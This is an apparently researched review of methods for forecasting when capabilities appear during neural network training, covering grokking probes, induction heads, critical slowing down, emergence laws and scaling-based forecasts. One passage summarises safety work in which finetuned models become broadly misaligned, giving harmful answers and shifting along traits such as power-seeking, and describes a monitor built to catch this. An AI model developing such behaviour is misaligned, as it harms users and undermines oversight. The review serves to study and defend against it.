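The combined forecaster also failed. It had learned to use the norm to avoid false alarms, which worked on ordinary runs but made it miss the transition in the altered ones. A simpler probe, which measured only whether useful structure had formed inside the network, still predicted the transition 4,400 to 16,400 steps in advance, but it was more prone to false alarms.

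Howe got better results with a rule that required the structure probe to fire while the norm was within a range that earlier work had shown to permit generalisation. Howe did not fit this range to the new data. The rule missed no events in the altered runs and still gave a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay. The rule depends on knowing why the norm matters, which is possible for grokking but would be harder for most abilities of a language model.

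Thresholds fitted on one task, arithmetic or digits, did not work on the other. On arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap on false alarms. Some blocked networks had formed so much of the expected structure that they looked closer to generalising than the successful networks did before their transitions.

### Signals that don't require a known mechanism

Howe also tried a probe that needed neither labels nor an account of how the network solves the task. In the first validation, it gave a lead of 34,200 steps and looked like the best signal in the study. But it raised false alarms in a confirmation test with new blocked runs, and closer inspection showed that it had mostly been detecting the altered training recipe.

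*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting a decline in networks that train without labels. One signal, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy inside the network, gave timely alarms in more runs after the researchers adjusted it using control runs. But all the additional timely alarms came from one type of network, where the signal also went off in most runs that had no decline.

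Another general measure, RankMe, has a better record of changing before an ability appears. It estimates how many dimensions a network's internal signals effectively use for a task. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps, and for every hard task it reached its minimum before accuracy passed 50%. On a set of logic questions, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model passed 50% about 49,000 steps after that minimum.

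Despite its long lead, the collapse is little help in predicting when an ability will appear, because it came at about the same time for all tasks, while the abilities appeared anywhere from step 100 to step 56,000. There is also little evidence about false alarms, because the small models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, and one of the two exceptions was in a run that ended early. The logic result comes from only 26 questions, and the model answered half of them correctly at the end of training.

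### Pythia and OLMo

Howe also looked for the previous-token head in models that other groups had trained. After 1.07 billion training tokens in Pythia, the head's score was already 0.37, while the copy advantage was only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint examined, about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. The precursor gave an earlier alarm than the best loss threshold in four of five Pythia models.

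In two generations of OLMo, the head also formed before the copying ability. In the first, the head had formed by 8 billion tokens, and the copy advantage passed 2 nats by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens with no copying ability, but the next checkpoint Howe used was at 21 billion, so the lead time is almost unknown.

Whether previous-token attention comes before induction heads also depends on how much of it counts as a precursor. Xu recorded when 30 heads in a model attended strongly to the previous token. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia reached that number at the same checkpoint where it formed three strong induction heads. OLMo 1B formed three strong induction heads at 23 billion tokens but didn't reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, because one previous-token head may be enough for induction, but a stricter threshold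 would have given no warning.

None of this tests whether the alarm can predict which seed will make the transition early. Howe argues that public collections can't test this because they contain only one run per configuration. The ten-seed Pythia sets from van der Wal and colleagues are an exception, but induction seems to form between the same two checkpoints in all ten runs, so they would all get the same date.

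The Allen Institute for AI reran the start of OLMo 2's training and saved the model every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens (*OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*). These more frequent checkpoints could narrow down when induction appeared in that run, but a single run can't show how much when it appears varies between seeds.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Van der Wal and colleagues also released the training data in the order each seed used, so researchers could repeat the first 1,000 steps of the small Pythia models and save checkpoints more often. Alternatively, they could try to forecast when each seed will pass the stricter copying test that Baherwani and colleagues used, since that time varies widely between seeds. The existing checkpoints might be frequent enough for that, but researchers would need to recalibrate Howe's rule for the different event.

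### Requirements for larger models

Howe's successful language-model forecasts all concern one ability, induction, in two-layer networks. Induction is unusually well suited to forecasting because researchers already knew which head had to form first. Nobody has identified a similar precursor for most abilities that developers worry about. To predict those, a forecaster would have to rely on general signals like those that failed above, or on the ability's own early improvement, which sometimes gives no information about timing.

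Researchers can monitor larger models when they know what to look for. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These models start giving harmful answers on many topics after extra training on a narrow one. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how far the model's internal signals had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

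This is closer to detection than to forecasting, because the monitor estimates how misaligned the model is now. It went off at or before the behavioural threshold in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, counting alarms that gave no advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues warn that changing the architecture, training method or training length may require recalibrating the monitor, as Howe found with grokking.

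Blocked runs are harder to obtain at this scale because, as Howe points out, a frontier developer usually has one run and no matching model that was unable to learn the ability. The nearest existing examples come from work on safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models learned much less about the subject but kept their general abilities. A forecaster could use such a pair to check whether an alarm for biological knowledge wrongly goes off on the filtered model.

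Even these models are only a partial substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge instead of a dangerous ability because models large enough to show such an ability were too expensive to train. Filtering also suits knowledge that comes from recognisable documents. It is much less clear what data a developer would remove to stop a model from learning to plan, and removing too much would change the rest of the run.

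Calibrated dates also need repeated successful runs. The interval rule that Howe used needs at least nine calibration runs to give a finite 90% interval, and with only nine, the margin is again the largest of their errors. A developer that trains its largest model once would have to take that margin from smaller models and assume that it still applies.

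## Do the warning signs of natural tipping points appear in training?

For most abilities, nobody knows which internal structure to watch, so a warning sign that didn't require this knowledge would be useful. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in lakes, fisheries and the ends of ice ages. Their main candidate is *critical slowing down*. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Anyone with a detailed training log could check it for the same pattern. But in nature the pattern often fails to distinguish systems that are about to tip from those that aren't, and there is hardly any evidence yet that it precedes transitions in training.

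### Why fluctuations grow

A ball in a steep bowl soon rolls back after a nudge. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball rolls further and takes longer to return, and once the bowl is flat, the ball can roll away and never return. Researchers call whatever flattens the bowl the *control parameter*. For a bee colony, it might be the death rate of foraging bees.

The same thing can happen to a network with a single weight. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from the value that minimises the loss, and let $h$ be the curvature there, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$ above its minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ by $-\eta hx$, and the random choice of training examples adds noise:

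$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-\eta h)\,x + \text{noise}.$$

Each step multiplies an old disturbance by $\varphi = 1-\eta h$. The noise is independent of the current $x$, so $\varphi$ is also the correlation between one value of $x$ and the next. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance $V$ is the same before and after a step. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $V = \varphi^2V + \sigma^2$, which gives

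$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.95 and a disturbance halves in about 14 steps. Lowering $h$ to 0.05 raises the correlation to 0.995, and a disturbance then takes about 138 steps to halve. The variance grows from about $10\sigma^2$ to about $100\sigma^2$. As $h$ approaches zero, the correlation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

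Detecting this requires frequent measurements. Values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi^k$. For $\varphi = 0.995$, that is 0.61 at 100 steps but less than 0.01 at 1,000 steps, the usual spacing of Pythia's checkpoints. Detection also requires a long record, because slow fluctuations provide few independent samples. At $\varphi = 0.995$, a variance estimated from 2,000 consecutive steps has a standard error of about 45%, so a tenfold rise would be detectable but a doubling might not be.

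### Failures in other sciences

The derivation assumes that the bowl flattens slowly enough for the fluctuations to keep up. Many sudden changes happen differently. Random noise can push a system over the edge of a bowl that hasn't changed shape. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) explains that such jumps are rare but very fast.

A collapse that happens by chance can still seem to have had a warning. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, where they could die out only through a quick run of bad luck, and that run raised the variance and correlation just before the collapse. They compare the error of trusting such signs to the *prosecutor's fallacy*, the argument that because an innocent person is unlikely to match the evidence, a person who matches is unlikely to be innocent. When they instead fitted a model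 of an approaching tipping point to the same collapses, the fit correctly showed no change in conditions. Studying only training runs that grokked carries the same risk of finding false warnings.

In some systems the signs reverse. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), Titus, Gelbaum and Watson simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory. As the territory shrank, each population recovered faster from disturbances, but a smaller disturbance could make it collapse. Variance and correlation fell by more than half, which would normally suggest growing stability, yet every population collapsed.

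Fast change can make the signs come too late. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly disturbed a laser and timed its recovery. At constant power, recovery was slowest at the threshold where the laser begins to emit light. When they raised the power quickly, recovery was slowest only after the power had passed it. An earlier attempt to measure the slowing had failed because it disturbed the power supply, which has no effect on the light below the threshold. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the usual signs can also be absent before a collapse in ecological models, depending on the direction in which the system loses stability.

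A system may also stay in a temporary state for a long time before it changes. *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) lists these long transients among the cases that may give no warning. The study covered thousands of pictures that Reddit users drew on a shared canvas, where one group could suddenly overwrite another's work. Some takeovers followed slowing down and others followed speeding up. A program trained on many measurements specific to the game predicted half of the takeovers due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, and did better than any of the generic signs. It learned from thousands of pictures, and a similar number of training runs would be feasible with small networks but not with the largest models.

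Epileptic seizures were once a favourite example of critical slowing down, but in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) found credible slowing in only two or three of 28 people, at 1–2% of their recording sites. They used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, covering 105 seizures. They compared variance and correlation in the hours before seizures with the rest of the recordings, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times. The real times gave a clearer difference than all 19 shuffled versions at about one in seven of the 1,647 sites, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance, but most of those sites showed speeding up. Both measures also followed a strong daily rhythm, which may have hidden a real signal.

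The signs did no better at predicting the collapse of honeybee hives. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperature records from five hives that collapsed and five that survived. It scored each sign by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so a coin flip would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66. With so few hives, all of these scores are within one standard deviation of chance. In simulations of a colony heading for collapse, the signs became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data.

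Even when the warning signs appear, they can rarely predict exactly when a change will come, as Masuda notes in *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems*. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability rose before financial crashes, but without critical slowing down. It also found seven similar rises that led to no crash.

### Do networks lose stability before a transition?

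Critical slowing down should precede a transition in training only if the network is losing stability, so it should appear before some transitions but not others. This is an inference from the equations, not an experimental finding.

With fixed data and settings, the loss surface stays the same throughout training. A network that starts near a saddle point is unstable from the first step, because $h$ is negative along the escape direction. If $h$ is −0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $\varphi$ is 1.005, and a disturbance in that direction grows by a factor of $e$ about every 200 steps. Because the disturbance never shrinks, the slowing recovery that warns of natural tipping points can't appear. Its variance rises, but only because the network is already escaping.

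A tipping point in the ecologists' sense requires a slowly changing variable. After a network has memorised its training data, the shrinking weight norm could be that variable, if the memorised solution becomes unstable below some norm. Clamping experiments by Truong and colleagues are evidence against a sharp threshold, since their networks generalised at every norm they tried. Developers also change the learning rate during training, and sometimes the data mix, which changes the loss surface. Either change could in principle push a network past a tipping point.

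These changes can also produce the warning signs without a tipping point. The table shows the results of applying the equation for $x$ to plain gradient descent, starting from $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$. The noise comes from random batches, so its size is proportional to the learning rate.

| Change | Correlation | Variance relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1 |
| Curvature falls to 0.05 | 0.995 | 9.8 |
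| Learning rate falls to 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Batches shrink to a tenth of their size | 0.95 | 10 |
| Curvature rises to 19.95 | −0.995 | 9.8 |

An alarm based on correlation alone would go off when a developer lowers the learning rate, as most do towards the end of a run, and one based on variance alone would go off when the batches shrink. Requiring both to rise avoids these false alarms but misses the case in the last row, where the curvature is so high that each step overshoots the minimum by almost the full starting distance. Training becomes unstable when $\eta h$ reaches 2. Real networks train with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, so the exact numbers would differ.

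### Evidence from networks

Some researchers have described their results in the language of tipping points without measuring recovery. Truong and colleagues consider their spectral entropy formula consistent with critical slowing down before grokking. The formula implies that entropy falls about four times as fast when it is at 0.62 as when it is at 0.70. But a network escaping from a saddle point also speeds up, so the formula can't show that the network was losing stability.

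Slowing does appear in the text that language models generate. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At low temperatures the 160-million-parameter Pythia repeats itself, and at high temperatures it writes nonsense. Near the boundary between the two, at a temperature of about 1, the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types takes longest to settle as the text goes on.

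Nakaishi and colleagues also examined earlier checkpoints. The boundary was absent at training step 16 and appeared around step 100, along with the slowing. But this slowing happens along the text, with the network's weights fixed and temperature as the control parameter. It doesn't show that the network recovers slowly from disturbances during training, and it appeared at the same time as the change in the text, not before it. More varied repeated patterns appeared around step 1,000, about when Pythia forms induction heads. One training run can't show whether the earlier change helps predict the later one.

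The most direct use of tipping-point mathematics is in *Feature Lottery?*, where Yang attaches a simple clustering model, or probe, to a network's internal signals. All the cluster centres start at the same point. The probe has a *precision*, $\beta$, which is higher when its clusters are narrower. The centres stay together while $\beta$ is below

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the signals in the direction where they vary most. Above $\beta_c$, the centres move apart. The curvature that holds them together is proportional to $\beta(1-\beta\lambda_{\max})$, which falls to zero at $\beta_c$, so this is a genuine loss of stability. However, it is the probe that becomes unstable, not necessarily the network. Yang also chooses the probe's starting precision and learning rate, which affect when the crossing happens.

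Yang trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the internal signals of a fully trained Pythia language model. This small network learns to represent the signals as combinations of many features, with only a few active at a time. The transition came at about step 261 of 20,000. Before then, how strongly a feature favoured one part of speech was almost unrelated to how strongly it did at the end of training. By step 1,000, the rank correlation was 0.41. For the top tenth of features at that step, an average of 82% of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly at the end of training belonged to one part of speech, compared with 47% for the bottom tenth.

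This forecasts, 19,000 steps ahead, which features will specialise, but it works only once the transition has happened. It doesn't forecast the transition itself. Yang dates the transition by the peak of a measure of how scattered the signals are within each class, and a peak can be identified only after the measure has started to fall.

In the grokking experiments, the probe gave a very early signal that didn't distinguish the runs that grokked from those that didn't. In all 15 runs, $\beta$ passed $\beta_c$ within the first 60 steps. At the standard settings, grokking came at about step 8,900, but three runs without weight decay had not grokked when training stopped at step 50,000. Yang argues that the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ at step 100, together with the weight decay, predicts whether and roughly when a network will grok. The predictive power seems to come entirely from the weight decay,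 because the ratio ended up highest in the three runs that had not grokked. Those three may have needed more time, since runs with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to grok.

Yang also compared two formulas for how the wait depends on weight decay. A power law fitted much better than a formula for random jumps over a barrier, which predicted a wait of only 88,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1. If grokking is a gradual drift, some measurement during the plateau could in principle show its progress, but $\beta/\beta_c$ doesn't seem to be the right measurement.

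Yang's last test used DINO, a method for training image networks without labels. In two altered runs, the ratio diverged from that of a normal run at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while accuracy diverged only at epoch 10. One of these runs ended with worse accuracy than normal and the other with better, so the ratio was an early sign that training had changed, but not of whether accuracy would end up better or worse. Yang chose the thresholds afterwards and trained only one network per setting.

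Few researchers have scored warning signs of this kind for both lead time and false alarms. Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer derived spectral warning signs for four kinds of transition but gave neither score. Howe's own label-free probe failed when tested on new control runs. Wang and colleagues scored their grokking alarm on both measures, but it uses a prediction error rather than recovery, variance or correlation.

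### A decisive test

Networks are easier to test for slowing than beehives because researchers can copy them. At regular points in a run, they could make two copies, slightly change the weights of one, train both on the same examples in the same order, and track the difference between them. If the difference shrinks more and more slowly as the transition approaches, the network is losing stability. If it grows from early in the plateau, the network is leaving a saddle point. If it shrinks at a steady rate right up to the transition, a random jump is more likely.

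The researchers should compare the copies' outputs instead of their weights, because large networks have many directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the output, and disturbances in those directions may never fade. They would also have to follow the copies for long enough to see a disturbance grow in the escape direction. In a network with 220,000 weights, the part of a random change that lies along any one direction is typically only about 0.2% of the size of the whole change. If the part along the escape direction grows by a factor of $e$ every 200 steps, it needs about 1,200 steps to reach the size of the original change.

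Slowing could be real and still be useless for forecasting, a distinction Proverbio and colleagues make for the beehives. The next step is to test whether variance and correlation in an ordinary training log give a usable alarm. The researchers would choose the quantity, window and threshold on one set of runs, then test them on fresh ones. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, they would need at least 59 blocked runs with no alarms. These runs must have the same learning-rate schedule, batch sizes and weight decay as the successful ones, since changes in those settings can produce the same signs. The alarm should also predict better than the training loss and the plain average of the same quantity, because in the beehives the average did better than either sign.

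Some runs should keep every setting fixed, while others change one setting, such as the weight decay, at different speeds. If gradually changing that setting removes stability, the alarm should come earlier when the setting changes more slowly, as the slowing did in the laser. If the alarm goes off just as often in the blocked runs, it would be responding to the schedule or to the general course of training.

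## Can smaller models show when a larger one will gain an ability?

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The smaller models all score at chance, so extending their trend predicts that the next model will too.

Flat results across model sizes misled experts in the case of Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

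As models get larger, they may improve at a task before their accuracy rises. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models that scored near chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise. Later researchers have done better, but their successful forecasts from models that lacked an ability extended to at most about four times those models' compute.

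### Loss as the measure of scale

Training compute is a poor measure of a model's progress. On the same arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 began to improve at about $2\times10^{22}$ training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed five times as many. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses the pre-training loss instead. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

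Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were the MMLU exam, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. All three models scored at chance on these four until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance throughout.

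A small model can therefore show when a larger one will gain an ability, if it trains for long enough to reach the same loss. For a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters roughly follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If the ability appears at loss $\eta$, the smallest model that will have it has

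$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. The answer is sensitive to the threshold. If $L_\infty$ is 1.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, lowering the estimated threshold from 2.2 to 2.15 raises the predicted size by 56%.

This method can't reveal a threshold that no model has crossed. Suppose one ability appears at a loss of 1.9 and another at 1.5, and the best existing model has a loss of 2.0. Every existing model would score at chance on both tasks, so the scores couldn't distinguish these abilities from each other or from one that never appears.

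A more sensitive score doesn't necessarily help. The researchers also used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all four answer options. It improved before the threshold, but the models had not yet beaten 0.75, the score for giving every option a 25% probability. They were moving towards an even guess, so extending the curve would not have predicted when they would start to do better than guessing.

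The 2.2 figure also applies only to models with the same training data and the same way of splitting text into tokens, because both affect the loss. To compare other models, a forecaster would need to measure their loss on a shared set of texts and correct for differences in vocabulary.

### Making the threshold visible by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, can bring out an ability in a model that otherwise scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models also have a loss threshold, but it is higher, so weaker models can reach it. More fine-tuning data raises it further. They measured the threshold with several amounts of data, then extrapolated to estimate the threshold for a model given only the few worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

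They describe performance as flat above the threshold and rising in a straight line below it:

$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B.$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $E$ is the threshold, $A$ is the slope and $B$ is the score at chance. The *emergence law* describes how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants.

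For an invented example, let $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.7$, using natural logarithms. The threshold loss is then 2.15 with 8,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.05 with 1,000 and 1.94 with 125. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 can observe all three thresholds. With only the five examples in a prompt, the law gives a threshold of 1.78, so the developer would expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning once the loss falls by another 0.12.

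Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (common sense) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored near chance on all four. The four forecasts were all within 0.1 nats of the thresholds they found when they included the larger models.

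They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still meet that standard.

| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used in the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is a little generous, because a forecast using somewhat later checkpoints narrowly failed. An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss 0.15 nats lower than LLaMA 2's. They convert this to about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast without a larger model trained on the same data.

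The method can also compare training data. A second version of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its training text. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They measured both versions' loss on the same outside texts so that the values were comparable.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It could speed up a change that pre-training would eventually produce, or bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use when prompted normally. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. An emergence law needs at least some models that can do the task after fine-tuning, so it can't help if they all remain at chance.

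### Sampling until the model succeeds

Another approach is to measure success rates that are too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced *PassUntil* in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. This method samples answers to a question until $r$ of them are right. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts.

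Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. PassUntil with $r = 1$ samples until the first correct solution, so it needs an average of 10,000 attempts per problem. The chance that 100,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000.

A single measurement is still rough. The first success comes between about attempt 500 and attempt 30,000 in 90% of cases, which gives estimates between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 30,000. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise but leaves a bias, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. At this success rate, the average estimate is about nine times too high with $r = 1$ and twice too high with $r = 2$. For $r$ of 2 or more, estimating the rate as $(r-1)/(K-1)$ would remove the bias.

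To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues start from the scaling law for loss. The logarithm of the probability of a correct answer is minus the total loss on its tokens. If that loss falls towards zero as a power of model size, the success rate is

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}),$$

with fitted constants $c$ and $\alpha$. Each time the model grows by a given factor, $-\ln P$ then shrinks by a fixed factor.

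In this invented example, a forecaster measures the first two success rates and calculates the other three.

| Parameters | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 problems, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (measured) | 0.01% | 99% |
| 400 million (measured) | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.6 billion (forecast) | 0.56% | 57% |
| 6.4 billion (forecast) | 2.1% | 13% |
| 26 billion (forecast) | 5.4% | 0.4% |

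The ordinary test would probably detect nothing until models reached at least 1.6 billion parameters, but results from the two smallest models are enough to draw the curve. The forecaster keeps the strict pass-or-fail criterion and measures the pass rate more finely, which is the reverse of the case where the choice of metric creates a jump.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They first fitted a scaling law to the average score on each test, then made a second forecast by fitting each question separately, partly using the loss on the correct answer.

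| Test | Actual success rate | Error using the average | Error fitting each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.05% is the best of its four results. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute. The largest model still failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so the experiment shows that low success rates grow predictably, but doesn't test whether the law predicts the size at which a model becomes reliable.

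The law fails for some abilities. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success grew increasingly faster than the law predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

One possible explanation is that a network has two ways of doing a task, each with its own scaling law, and the better one determines the result. Small models may then rely on a weak method that improves slowly, while large models rely on a different one. In that case, measuring the small models provides little information about the method that large models will use. Hu and colleagues found that a curve based on two methods fits the data well, but they fitted it to results they already had and did not use it to make forecasts.

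PassUntil also needs a task that a model can't pass by guessing. On a four-option question, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides a success rate of 1 in 10,000. The fine-tuning method doesn't have this restriction, and two of its four benchmarks were multiple-choice.

### Common factors across public models

Both methods require a series of related models, which few researchers can afford to train. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* instead uses 77 public models from 21 families. The same amount of compute produces different results in different families, so the paper replaces compute with a measure based on benchmark scores.

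They collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for combinations that explain most of the differences between models. Three were enough to explain about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% alone. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. If a model's values on these factors are $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, its accuracy $y$ on some other task is roughly given by

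$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+c,$$

where the $\beta$s and $c$ are constants fitted for that task. Accuracy then follows an S-shaped curve, and models at its lower end show where the rise will come.

A simplified case with one factor shows why it helps to use so many models. Suppose one model scores 1% and another, one unit higher on the factor, scores 3%. The curve through these points reaches 50% at 4.1 units above the first model. If the second model had scored 2%, the curve would reach 50% at 6.5 units. With only a few models, a one-point error can greatly change the forecast.

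The researchers fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and tested them on 30 models that had used more, up to 75 times as much. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did, often using models that scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of LLaMA 2's, because otherwise too many of the fitted models could already do them.

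The same method predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from the results of weaker models alone. The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released by September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The curves for the emergent tasks predicted these models' performance well.

However, each prediction used the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so the method predicts one ability of a finished model from its other abilities. This is helpful if the predicted ability is expensive to test. To make a forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict the three factors. This may be feasible, because the first factor rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within a model family, but it adds another source of error.

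### Earlier checkpoints of the same run

If models with the same loss perform alike, an early checkpoint of a large model can be used in place of a smaller model. Two studies from 2026 use early checkpoints this way.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each token, rather than asking it to solve the problem. They do this because a model that can't find a crucial step may still assign it a high probability. From these predictions they calculate 80 *proxy metrics*. One is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, with more weight given to common tokens. Berti and colleagues describe an earlier form of the idea, which uses simpler tasks as proxies for the ability of interest.

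Patel and colleagues studied the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose a proxy using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and fitted a curve relating it to accuracy. They then compared the curve's prediction with the actual accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The proxy gave the best predictions on five benchmarks, and either loss or compute did on each of the other five.

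A complete forecast also requires predicting the proxy's future value. In another test, Patel and colleagues fitted proxies for six much harder benchmarks up to step 350,000 and extended the curves over the rest of training, about four times as far. The average error was 3% of the proxy's total range. But they didn't show that these proxies predict accuracy during pre-training. Without that evidence, a forecaster doesn't know what level a proxy has to reach and can't use its curve to predict when the model will gain the ability. This matters most for hard benchmarks, where a model is most likely to be stuck at chance.

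Very small models can also show which training data will work best. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 sets of training text. For more than 85% of the possible pairs of sets, they correctly predicted which set would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing small models by their benchmark scores instead took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

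Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network, or probe, to estimate the probability that a model will answer a question correctly from the model's internal signals as it processes the question. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B still worked at the end of pre-training. Given one question the final model usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the probe gave the first a higher probability about 75% of the time. A probe for Apertus 8B, another open model, did about as well.

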